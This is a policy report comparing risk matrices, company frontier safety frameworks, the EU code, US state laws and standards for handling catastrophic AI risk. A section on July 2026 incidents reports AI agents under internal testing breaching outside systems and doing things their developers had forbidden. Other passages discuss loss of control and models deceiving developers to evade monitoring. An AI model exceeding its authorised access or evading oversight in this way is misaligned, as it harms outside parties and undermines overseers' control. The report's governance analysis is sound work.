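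Multiplying the ratings makes this worse. The numbers 1 to 5 form an ordinal scale, which shows only order, like finishing places in a race. The runner in fourth place did not take four times as long as the winner. Krisper points out that multiplication has no defined meaning on such a scale, and that people accept it only because the labels look like numbers, when they stand for words such as "unlikely" and "severe".

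The accident is 3,000 times more likely than the mass-casualty event, which kills 500,000 times as many people. The matrix reduces the difference in likelihood to a factor of 4 and the difference in deaths to a factor of 1.25. Because it shrinks the difference in deaths far more, likelihood decides the ranking.

Krisper gives an everyday example with the same structure, in which the ranking of two leaks depends on how an assessor rounds a frequency. A car leaks half a litre of oil every week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. Over a year the car loses 26 litres and the plane 200. On Krisper's four-point impact scale, whose top level starts at 10 litres, the car's leak scores 2 and the plane's scores 4. For frequency, the car's weekly leak scores 3, but the plane's twice-yearly leak falls between "yearly", which scores 1, and "monthly", which scores 2. If the assessor chooses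 "yearly", the plane's total is 4 × 1 = 4 and the car's is 2 × 3 = 6, which wrongly ranks the car's leak higher. If the assessor chooses "monthly", the plane's total is 4 × 2 = 8, and its leak correctly ranks higher.

Matrices can also overrate rare and severe events. The risk analyst Anthony Cox proved this in 2008, and Vatanpour and colleagues explain his argument. Cox used a two-by-two matrix that rates a risk "low" if its severity and frequency are both low, "high" if both are high, and "medium" otherwise. Suppose that more severe risks are less frequent, so that frequency = 0.75 − severity, and that "high" begins at 0.5. A risk with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35, so the matrix rates it low, although severity times frequency is 0.14. A risk with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05, so the matrix rates it medium, although severity times frequency is only 0.035. Someone who followed the matrix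 would deal with the smaller risk first, and so would do worse than someone who chose at random.

This pattern is common because organisations work hard to make their worst accidents rare. Vatanpour and colleagues used data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit in Canada to test whether the pattern causes problems. Severity and frequency were negatively correlated (−0.81). The matrix's "low" class contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix never placed a real infection in a higher class than one with a greater calculated risk. They found such reversals only after adding invented data points that fitted the same pattern, and concluded that organisations should keep using matrices, with care.

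That is good evidence that a well-made matrix can work for a familiar set of hazards, but weaker evidence that one can work for catastrophic risk from AI. The researchers used logarithmic scales, in which each step is a tenfold increase, and even the worst infections fell within them. A mass-casualty event lies far beyond the top of an ordinary company's scale, and there is no equivalent of the infection register to check the ratings against.

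The third cause is counting only the organisation's own losses, which will put the risks in the wrong order even if the arithmetic is correct. Suppose the machinery accident would cost the company $4 million in compensation and lost production, and the company is worth $100 million. The accident's expected cost is 0.3 × $4 million = $1.2 million a year. The mass-casualty event would bankrupt the company, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so the expected cost is at most 0.0001 × $100 million = $10,000 a year. The calculation leaves out the losses to everyone else. ISO/IEC 42001 guards against this by requiring organisations to assess consequences for societies.

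Cumulative social harm causes a different problem, because a matrix scores one event at a time. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard on risk assessment techniques, which says that users cannot combine risks in a matrix, for example by counting a certain number of low risks as one medium risk. If an AI system slightly worsens the judgement of ten million people, each case scores 1 for severity and the matrix never shows the total harm. To include it, the assessor would have to define the total effect over several years as a single risk and score that.

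### Longer scales

The simplest fix is to extend the severity scale. In the illustrative matrix, level 5 could cover 10 to 99 deaths, level 6 could cover 100 to 999, and so on up to level 10 for one million or more. The mass-casualty event then scores 1 × 10 = 10, which is above the threshold, so the organisation has to treat it. But the accident still scores 16 and ranks higher.

Adding the ratings fixes the order. The accident gets 4 + 4 = 8 and the mass-casualty event 1 + 10 = 11. This works because each step now stands for a factor of ten, and adding the powers of ten is the same as multiplying the quantities themselves:

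log(expected deaths) = log(probability) + log(deaths)

The organisation would need a new treatment threshold, because sums and products are not comparable. It would also need more levels at the bottom of the likelihood scale, where one chance in 10,000 and one in a billion currently have the same rating. The method doesn't work properly for the injury levels, 1 to 3, unless the organisation decides how many injuries of each kind equal one death.

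The car industry already does something similar. Krisper describes a hazard analysis in ISO 26262, a standard on the safety of vehicle electronics, that adds together ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, all on roughly logarithmic scales. He would drop ratings altogether, because he thinks the classes still have vague borders and hide how unsure the assessor is. An assessor would instead estimate a range for each probability and each loss, run a computer simulation many times with values drawn from those ranges, and plot the chance of exceeding each level of loss. The organisation could then compare this curve with the losses it is willing to tolerate.

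Longer scales allow finer distinctions, but they can also reduce confidence in the result when data are scarce, according to *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health*. Data on AI catastrophes are very scarce. Clear definitions help a little. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which describes the European Food Safety Authority's approach, recommends giving each level of a matrix's output an unambiguous and preferably numerical meaning. For example, "Level 9: 100,000 to 999,999 deaths" is less open to interpretation than "catastrophic".

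### A separate rule for the worst class

An organisation can also take the worst outcomes out of the scoring. For example, a rule might send any plausible event that could kill 1,000 or more people to the governing body, whatever its likelihood rating. That body could still consider the likelihood when deciding what to do.

The US military standard MIL-STD-882C, which Krisper reproduces, has a mild version of this rule. Its matrix is a look-up table and involves no multiplication. An improbable "critical" hazard gets a low rating, but a "catastrophic" one gets at least a medium rating however improbable it is. The Eticas audit method has a similar safeguard at a later stage. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade each risk by the worst result among its tests, because averaging the 84 per cent leak with the test that found nothing would have obscured it.

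The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends containing frequent, fast-spreading harms quickly. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set capability thresholds in advance and keep the option of shutting the system down. Acting earlier on the second kind of harm makes sense because an organisation may not get the chance to learn from a pandemic as it can from many small failures.

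Such a rule needs the word "plausible" because someone could imagine a route from almost any software to disaster, and a board that received reports on every such route would soon stop reading them. But the word also lets a manager avoid reporting by calling every disaster implausible.

### Scenario analysis

Chin tests the plausibility of all six catastrophic risks by writing out a scenario for each. Each scenario begins with a hazard, which leads to an event and then to a consequence. For CBRN weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The analyst fills in the steps between them and looks for points where someone could interrupt the sequence.

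The hypothetical developer with the biology model could write down three steps and give each a probability. These numbers are invented as well:

1. Someone with serious intent tries to use the model to make a pathogen in a given year: 0.1.
2. The model's safeguards fail and it gives them substantial help: 0.05.
3. They obtain the materials, make the pathogen and release it: 0.02.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, the figure in the worked example. The chain is more useful than the figure alone because people can argue about each step separately. The developer can test the second step by asking a red team to get past the safeguards. If better safeguards cut that probability from 0.05 to 0.01, the overall risk falls by four-fifths. A biologist might object that the third step would be much more likely with a capable model's help, and the developer could then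 revise only that number.

The method suits this kind of chain better than a slow change with many causes. Chin treats gradual loss of control as a separate risk from sudden loss, and warns that some harms arise through feedback between systems that each work as intended. Multiplying a few probabilities can't give the chance of such harms, but a written scenario can still show what to monitor, such as how many decisions people have stopped checking.

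### The objection that the probabilities are guesses

There is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate an annual probability of 0.0001, and the real figure might be a hundred times higher or lower. Multiplying 0.0001 by a million deaths gives 100 expected deaths a year, which looks like a measurement and may persuade a board to spend money that would have saved more lives if spent on factory safety. Baum, whose formula for NIST relied on such estimates, conceded that they are difficult, and the World Internet Conference says that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain "insufficiently understood".

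The objection is correct about the numbers, but it also applies to the matrix. Rating an event 1 for likelihood is a guess too, though a less visible one. Leaving the event out of the assessment treats its probability as zero, which is the hardest guess to defend. Some researchers covered by the animal health review refuse to use matrices because a grid can look scientific while resting on personal judgement.

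A guess may also be good enough for the decision. In the worked example, the mass-casualty event has more expected deaths than the accident as long as its probability is above 0.6 ÷ 1,000,000, or about one in 1.7 million a year. The estimate of one in 10,000 could be about 167 times too high without changing which risk ranks first. The developer only needs to know whether the probability is above or below that threshold, and an expert who could not choose between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 could still answer that.

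Some ways of guessing are also better than others. Baum suggested to NIST that developers assess risk factors, and pointed it to established methods for drawing estimates from experts. He also wanted developers to update the analysis at key stages, for example at least once a year or whenever new information arrived. A new model would usually count as new information.

These replies become less convincing as the imagined harm grows. With 8.2 billion people alive, a one-in-ten-billion annual chance of extinction comes to 0.82 expected deaths a year, more than the machinery accident. No expert can tell one in ten billion from one in ten trillion, so the ranking depends on a probability that nobody can justify. An organisation that ranked its risks by expected deaths alone could ignore real accidents in favour of whichever imagined scenario had the most deaths.

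The separate rule works better here because it requires a credible scenario and a decision in advance, rather than a precise probability. People will still disagree about what is credible, but they can use test results as evidence. The biology developer's board could decide today not to release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen, even if half its members put the annual risk at one in 10,000 and the other half at one in a million.

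## What company safety frameworks, the EU code and state laws add

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's own policy that ties dangerous model capabilities to safeguards and to decisions on training or release. Its core is deciding in advance which test result would stop a release. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. These policies and laws apply to far fewer organisations than IEEE 2863 or ISO/IEC 42001, but they name dangers that the general standards mostly cover only with broad words like "safety" and "societies".

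### How a frontier safety framework works

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, found that the frameworks differ in detail but share a basic structure. It would take the hypothetical developer with the biology model through five steps:

1. The developer names a danger, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a capability threshold, for example "gives a novice substantial help with a known pathogen".
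3. It tests the model against the threshold. Microsoft looks first for early signs of a dangerous capability and runs a deeper assessment only if it finds them.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. These might be filters that block dangerous answers, or security that makes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal.
5. Senior people decide whether to go ahead. Meta's 2025 framework linked its thresholds to three possible decisions: stop development, do not release, or release.

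The thresholds serve as risk criteria. They don't require anyone to estimate the annual probability of a pandemic, so they avoid the arithmetic that can lead a risk matrix to rank a mass-casualty event below a machinery accident. But risk also depends on how a model is deployed, which a threshold based only on capability leaves out. The same biology model is much more dangerous on a public website than on an isolated computer.

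### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The second version, from April 2025, covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is well above California's but well below any of the global ones.

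Each category has two levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model could create new ways of causing severe harm, so OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards in place during development.

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either sudden or impossible to undo. These conditions keep the list short but exclude harms that build up over many years. Some capabilities related to loss of control, including long-range autonomy, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards, are also outside the tracked categories. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists these three as "research categories", for which the company is still developing threat models and tests. OpenAI handles persuasion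 under other policies.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out that OpenAI had not specified its response to Critical capabilities. Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had done so. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra in August, before it had confirmed that the model was at the Critical level.

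The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. Since then it has published parts of its new approach separately. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

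OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out different protections for each stage: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse after release. OpenAI may have replaced its 2025 framework, so it is worth checking before relying on it.

### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a much stronger promise. It publicly committed the company not to train or release any model capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that policy in February 2026, and this report considers version 3.4, in effect since 8 July.

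Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The policy's thresholds apply to both.

| Threshold | What the AI could do | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use them | Keep current protections or better, including filters, access controls and security against theft |
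| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the few experts needed to design a weapon whose effects could match Covid-19 or worse | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the AI's capabilities, its tendencies and how Anthropic monitors it |
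| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log all critical development work, assess alignment and pursue much stronger security |

Cyberattacks have no separate row, although OpenAI makes them one of its three tracked categories. Anthropic's policy also defines catastrophe more loosely than a statute does. It uses the term in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Anthropic addresses SB 53's numerical definition in separate documents.

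Anthropic's promise to delay development and deployment now depends on its competitors. It will delay if it has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic can end it earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

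"Highly capable" here means that the model crosses the automated research threshold. A model that crossed only a biological weapons threshold would not trigger either commitment to delay. Anthropic would still have to apply the protections in its own plan. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to pause.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones determine the pace of development, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a reasonable argument against an unconditional pause. But both commitments in the new version depend on evidence about rivals' unreleased models and safeguards. Anthropic admits it will often lack this evidence, and in a close race it might never have enough to trigger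 either commitment. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to relax some requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

Thresholds are also becoming harder to apply. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's earlier threshold for automated research, but said that this was increasingly difficult to establish with confidence and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

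The new policy requires more disclosure than the old one. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some internal ones. Each report must explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight duties, must also approve it if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make Anthropic's contribution to the risk small.

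Outside checks are more limited. Anthropic must get a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for one. Much like the audit for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a separate review about once a year checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures but not whether the outcomes were safe.

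Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of its next training run from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on later ones. According to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that it would extend the delay if its safety work was not far enough along. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a plan for a policy on the pace of research, so the company's commitments may change again soon.

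### The Oxford comparison with risk management standards

Ziosi and Gealy's team, led from the University of Oxford, published its comparison in October 2025. It set the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta against four ISO and IEC documents:

- ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management.
- ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI.
- ISO/IEC Guide 51, on including safety in standards.
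- ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices.

The comparison did not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail because risk management is only one part of the management system that standard covers. The findings therefore do not show how a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would compare, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety framework.

| Stage | What the frameworks lack | What the standards lack | Recommendation |
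|---|---|---|---|
| Management | A clear commitment to provide enough resources | Explicit incident reporting, and much on outside testing | Make top management responsible, separate oversight from management, and define when to involve outside experts |
| Risk criteria | Reasons for each threshold, and a link to severity and likelihood | Guidance for models with no single purpose | Justify thresholds and link them to both |
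| Identification | A systematic search beyond a fixed list of dangers | Techniques proven for frontier AI | Explain how the process finds new risks as well as known ones |
| Analysis | Much besides tests of the model | Early-warning tests that trigger deeper ones | Combine several methods and convert the results into estimates of risk |
| Evaluation | Detail on how evidence leads to a decision | Decisions tied to particular capabilities | List the options in advance, including stopping development |
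| Treatment | Plans for putting safeguards into practice | Safeguards specific to frontier models | Check that safeguards work and assess the risk that remains |

The row on risk criteria matters most for catastrophic harm. Aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, which Ziosi and colleagues convert to about one in 114,155 years of continuous operation. The AI frameworks mostly describe a scenario to avoid, without setting a numerical limit. It is therefore unclear whether one company's top biological threshold represents the same level of risk as its top threshold for automated research, or as another company's biological threshold.

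A working group could easily misuse this finding by demanding a probability for every threshold. Aviation can calculate failure rates from a long record of flights and accidents, but frontier AI has no such record. Ziosi and colleagues ask companies to explain why they chose numbers or descriptions and how they dealt with uncertainty, which is more achievable.

The comparison is based on published documents, and a company may do more or less internally than its framework describes. It also does not test whether any of these methods prevents harm. It still helps drafters by showing that the two kinds of document have different gaps. Drafters of a general standard could borrow capability thresholds and incident reporting from the frameworks, and companies could add the standards' search for unfamiliar risks to their frameworks.

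### The EU code's safety and security chapter

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025 to help providers meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but the duties also apply to providers that don't sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

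That chapter requires each signatory to have a safety framework of its own and to assess four specified systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence.
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, safety and society as a whole, and the code's examples include non-human welfare. The code therefore combines a fixed list of risks, like those in company frameworks, with some of the open-ended search found in risk management standards.

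For each specified risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers based at least partly on what the model can do. One tier must be a level the model has not yet reached. The signatory must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for uncertainties, such as flaws in its tests or safeguards that stop working. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

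The developer still chooses the tiers, so a lenient developer could set them too high. But unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the EU code requires developers that sign it to show their reasoning to a regulator. They send their framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

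The code sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident involving a model, counted from when the signatory learns of the model's involvement:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

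The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers were scheduled to begin in August 2026. The code is meant to serve until European standards for these models exist. Providers can use it to show compliance, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In its published framework, a large developer must describe how it:

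- sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities;
- applies safeguards and uses outside parties to assess them;
- protects unreleased model weights;
- responds to critical safety incidents; and
- manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight.

The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

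SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk, so a company could publish weak thresholds and comply with the law by keeping to them. The law also does not require any particular standard, and its clause on national and international standards names neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework. A standards body could therefore publish a new recommended practice on catastrophic risk that becomes part of what developers have to discuss, without any change to the law.

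New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought its text close to California's, and both laws require developers to publish a framework and explain how they use standards. New York gives developers much less time than California to report an incident: 72 hours after they determine that one has occurred or have reasonable grounds to believe it has. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law.

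Illinois's SB 315 belongs to the same group, but complying with California's law may not be enough to comply with it. Laws with similar wording can differ on an important duty, as New York's deadline shows. A developer would need to check the Illinois law's start date, how it defines an incident and whether it requires an outside audit.

### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, is national guidance for developers, service providers and users, so it covers many more kinds of organisation than SB 53. The framework is voluntary, but regulators and standards bodies can turn its recommendations into binding rules or technical standards.

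Version 2.0, from September 2025, named the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the possibility that AI could escape human control. It also proposed grading risks by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. Including spread is useful because a fault that does little damage in one hospital could be serious in a thousand. Version 3.0 may word these points differently, so it is worth checking before citing the framework for them.

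### The July 2026 testing incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then found that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of models doing things in tests that their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some models intruded on outside websites, so far without significant consequences.

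None of this was a catastrophe under any of the earlier definitions. It is still a useful test of the instruments because the model was not on sale, the victim was an outside organisation, and the event was a serious warning even without any deaths.

| Instrument | Does it cover internal testing? | Does it cover an intrusion that injures nobody? | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
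| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Yes, at the Critical level | Only as evidence of a dangerous capability | No duty to an authority |
| Anthropic's policy | Partly, mainly for models in internal use | Only as evidence of a larger risk | Possibly in a later Risk Report |
| EU code | Probably, for a model intended for the EU market | Yes, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, within 5 days |
| SB 53 | Yes, if the test counts as internal use | Usually not | Only if it meets the law's definition |
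| RAISE Act | Not yet in force in July | Not yet in force in July | Not yet in force in July |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | If the organisation includes it in scope | Partly, through impact assessment | No duty to an authority |
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Yes | Yes, as harm to an organisation | No, it is voluntary |
| IEEE 2863 | Probably | Unknown | Incident response is named, but outside reporting is unknown |

Internal testing is the best covered of the three. NIST includes development, and SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use. The EU code applies throughout a model's life cycle, which starts with the main training run according to the Commission's guidelines. However, a developer could argue that a purely experimental model never becomes subject to the AI Act.

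The position on harm to third parties is worse. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if the test was designed to provoke such behaviour.

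An intrusion that injured nobody and caused limited damage would fall outside the first three. The fourth could apply, but only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself, and lawyers could dispute what the test was designed to provoke. Hugging Face might have other remedies under ordinary computer intrusion laws, though offences that require intent are hard to apply when no person intended the intrusion.

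SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. If a developer promised to isolate its test systems and failed to, the attorney general could seek a penalty even though the incident itself didn't have to be reported. In this respect, a detailed framework creates more legal risk than a vague one, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An attorney general can sue over such incidents under several laws, so the lawsuit alone does not settle whether SB 53 covers them.

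The World Internet Conference used public information up to the end of August 2026 to assess 24 countries, and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

The companies have changed their practices since July. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI isolated more of its internal work from outside networks and built a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. It has also agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. ITPro reports that two of them, Apollo Research and METR, will examine whether OpenAI's models might act against their developers' intentions and whether its monitoring would detect this. OpenAI links this access to the White House Accord on Super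 Intelligence, an agreement between leading AI companies and the US president. The accord is voluntary, so outside organisations have no legal right to the access.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five principles, including risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in companies. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the risk assessments to cover models that companies use only internally, which would make it harder to leave out a test system. Lawmakers would still need to define reportable incidents separately and include break-ins where nobody was hurt.

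## Deciding whether general standards should cover catastrophic risk

A general standard should probably require every organisation to ask whether its AI could contribute to mass death, and require much more only of those that answer yes. Company safety frameworks and the newer laws apply mainly to developers of the most capable models. A power company that rents such a model may have only a general standard to follow. But most organisations that adopt a general standard could not cause a catastrophe, and they would have to pay for any extra paperwork.

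### What boards pay attention to

The most intuitive argument for naming catastrophic risk in a standard is that boards have limited time, so the topics a standard lists are likely to shape their agendas. The evidence for this is indirect. Cihon points to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017 and spread greener practices to middling firms that did not otherwise compete on their environmental record. A management standard can therefore get ordinary companies to work on a harm that falls mostly on other people. However, certification earned those firms credit with environmental regulators, and nobody yet offers a similar reward for work on catastrophic AI risk. Cihon also notes that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems.

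Critics can reply that organisations have limited attention, and that work on pandemics takes time away from problems such as a biased hiring tool. TechTarget, a trade publication, reports that policymakers respond quickly to cybersecurity and misuse but treat fairness, labour and accountability with far less urgency. In many companies, security teams have taken over AI governance while responsible-AI work has no clear owner. One interviewee points out that a perfectly secure model can still be the wrong tool for deciding whom to hire. TechTarget's report is based on a US executive order and industry interviews, so it shows that the concern exists but not how large the effect is.

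Many of the same measures help prevent both discrimination and catastrophe, including an inventory of AI systems, a way to report incidents and a manager with the power to stop a launch. The objection would be serious if a standard required a long catastrophe assessment from every company, but it is a weak objection to adding a question that most boards could answer in minutes.

### Laws, contracts and insurance

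O’Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe how safety practices often become law in the United States. Industry experts settle on a practice, a private standards body turns it into a standard, and a legislature or agency then refers to the standard. O’Keefe and colleagues worry that policymakers will overlook good practices for very powerful AI because nobody wrote them into a standard in time.

According to Cihon, project managers at the US Department of Defense can cite a standard in a request for bids, include it in the contract and use it to judge the contractor's work. For one engineering standard, the department tells managers to remove the parts that don't fit their project. Deleting an irrelevant clause on catastrophic risk is much easier for a buyer than writing one from scratch.

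Insurers could also add pressure. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest that insurers consider which standards a customer has passed an audit against, and perhaps refuse cover to customers who have not met certain standards. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in the proposal. The paper concedes that insuring against weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control will require purpose-built institutions, such as a mutual insurer for AI developers or a government backstop.

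Who writes a standard matters more as the standard gains force. If a law adopts a standard that sets an acceptable risk of mass death, a private committee has made that choice for everyone. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that industry employees are heavily represented in standards bodies and that these bodies are less accountable to the public than a legislature. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that neither engineers nor self-certifying companies can decide acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. It proposes that a public process choose the rates and that bodies such as IEEE and ISO then turn them into technical standards. It says no major jurisdiction has chosen such rates through a public process.

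If general standards leave out catastrophic risk, each company, rather than the public, will decide how much risk is acceptable, perhaps without keeping a record. A standard can require a company to set its own limit, name the people who approved it and explain their reasons. The objection about authority still rules out a standard that says "an annual risk of one in a million is acceptable", at least until a public body has chosen that number.

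### Organisations that never build a model

Trout and colleagues give a reason to take Baum's concern about critical infrastructure seriously. Three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80 per cent of deployments, so a defect in one model could affect many organisations at once.

Suppose two power companies, a water utility and an ambulance service all rent the same AI model from one supplier. Each assesses its own system and concludes that it could cope with a failure by borrowing staff and equipment from its neighbours. Then a faulty update disables all four systems on the same afternoon, and the neighbours have nothing to lend. A safety framework for developers would apply to the supplier, but the supplier may not know whether the ambulance service can still dispatch vehicles by hand, and only the ambulance service can make sure that it can.

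Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that organisations that deploy a model would act too late, or do too little, to prevent the most severe harms. This is convincing for a model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen, because the developer is much better placed to block the answer. It is less convincing for a blackout, because the power company deploying the model controls the backup.

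The more serious problem is cost. Cihon reports that ISO 14001 certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility. A clause on catastrophic risk would add only a fraction of that, but a bakery with a chatbot would gain nothing from it. Auditors who carry out thousands of pointless assessments could also get used to skimming the section, even in the few cases where it matters. These are sufficient reasons not to apply the full requirements to every organisation, but a short screening question would mostly avoid both problems.

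### Whether the methods are ready

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable models. Most AI risk standards date from before these models and assume a system with one narrow purpose. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because what a model can do varies with its instructions and the tools connected to it. If a committee standardised a weak test now, companies could keep passing it for years after researchers had found a better one.

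Standards are also slow to change. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls the formal processes "notoriously slow". IEEE approved the 2863 project in February 2020 and took more than six years to approve the finished text. Trout and colleagues say that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two.

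Both objections are strong against putting particular tests or capability scores into a general standard, but much weaker against assigning responsibilities, since a board can decide in advance who can stop a release, and on what grounds, without any new science. Ziosi and colleagues also distinguish problems on which experts disagree from problems where experts agree on a practice but organisations have failed to implement it. A standard could help with the second group now. As for speed, O'Keefe and colleagues point out that standards bodies are still faster than many government processes.

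### What an omission implies

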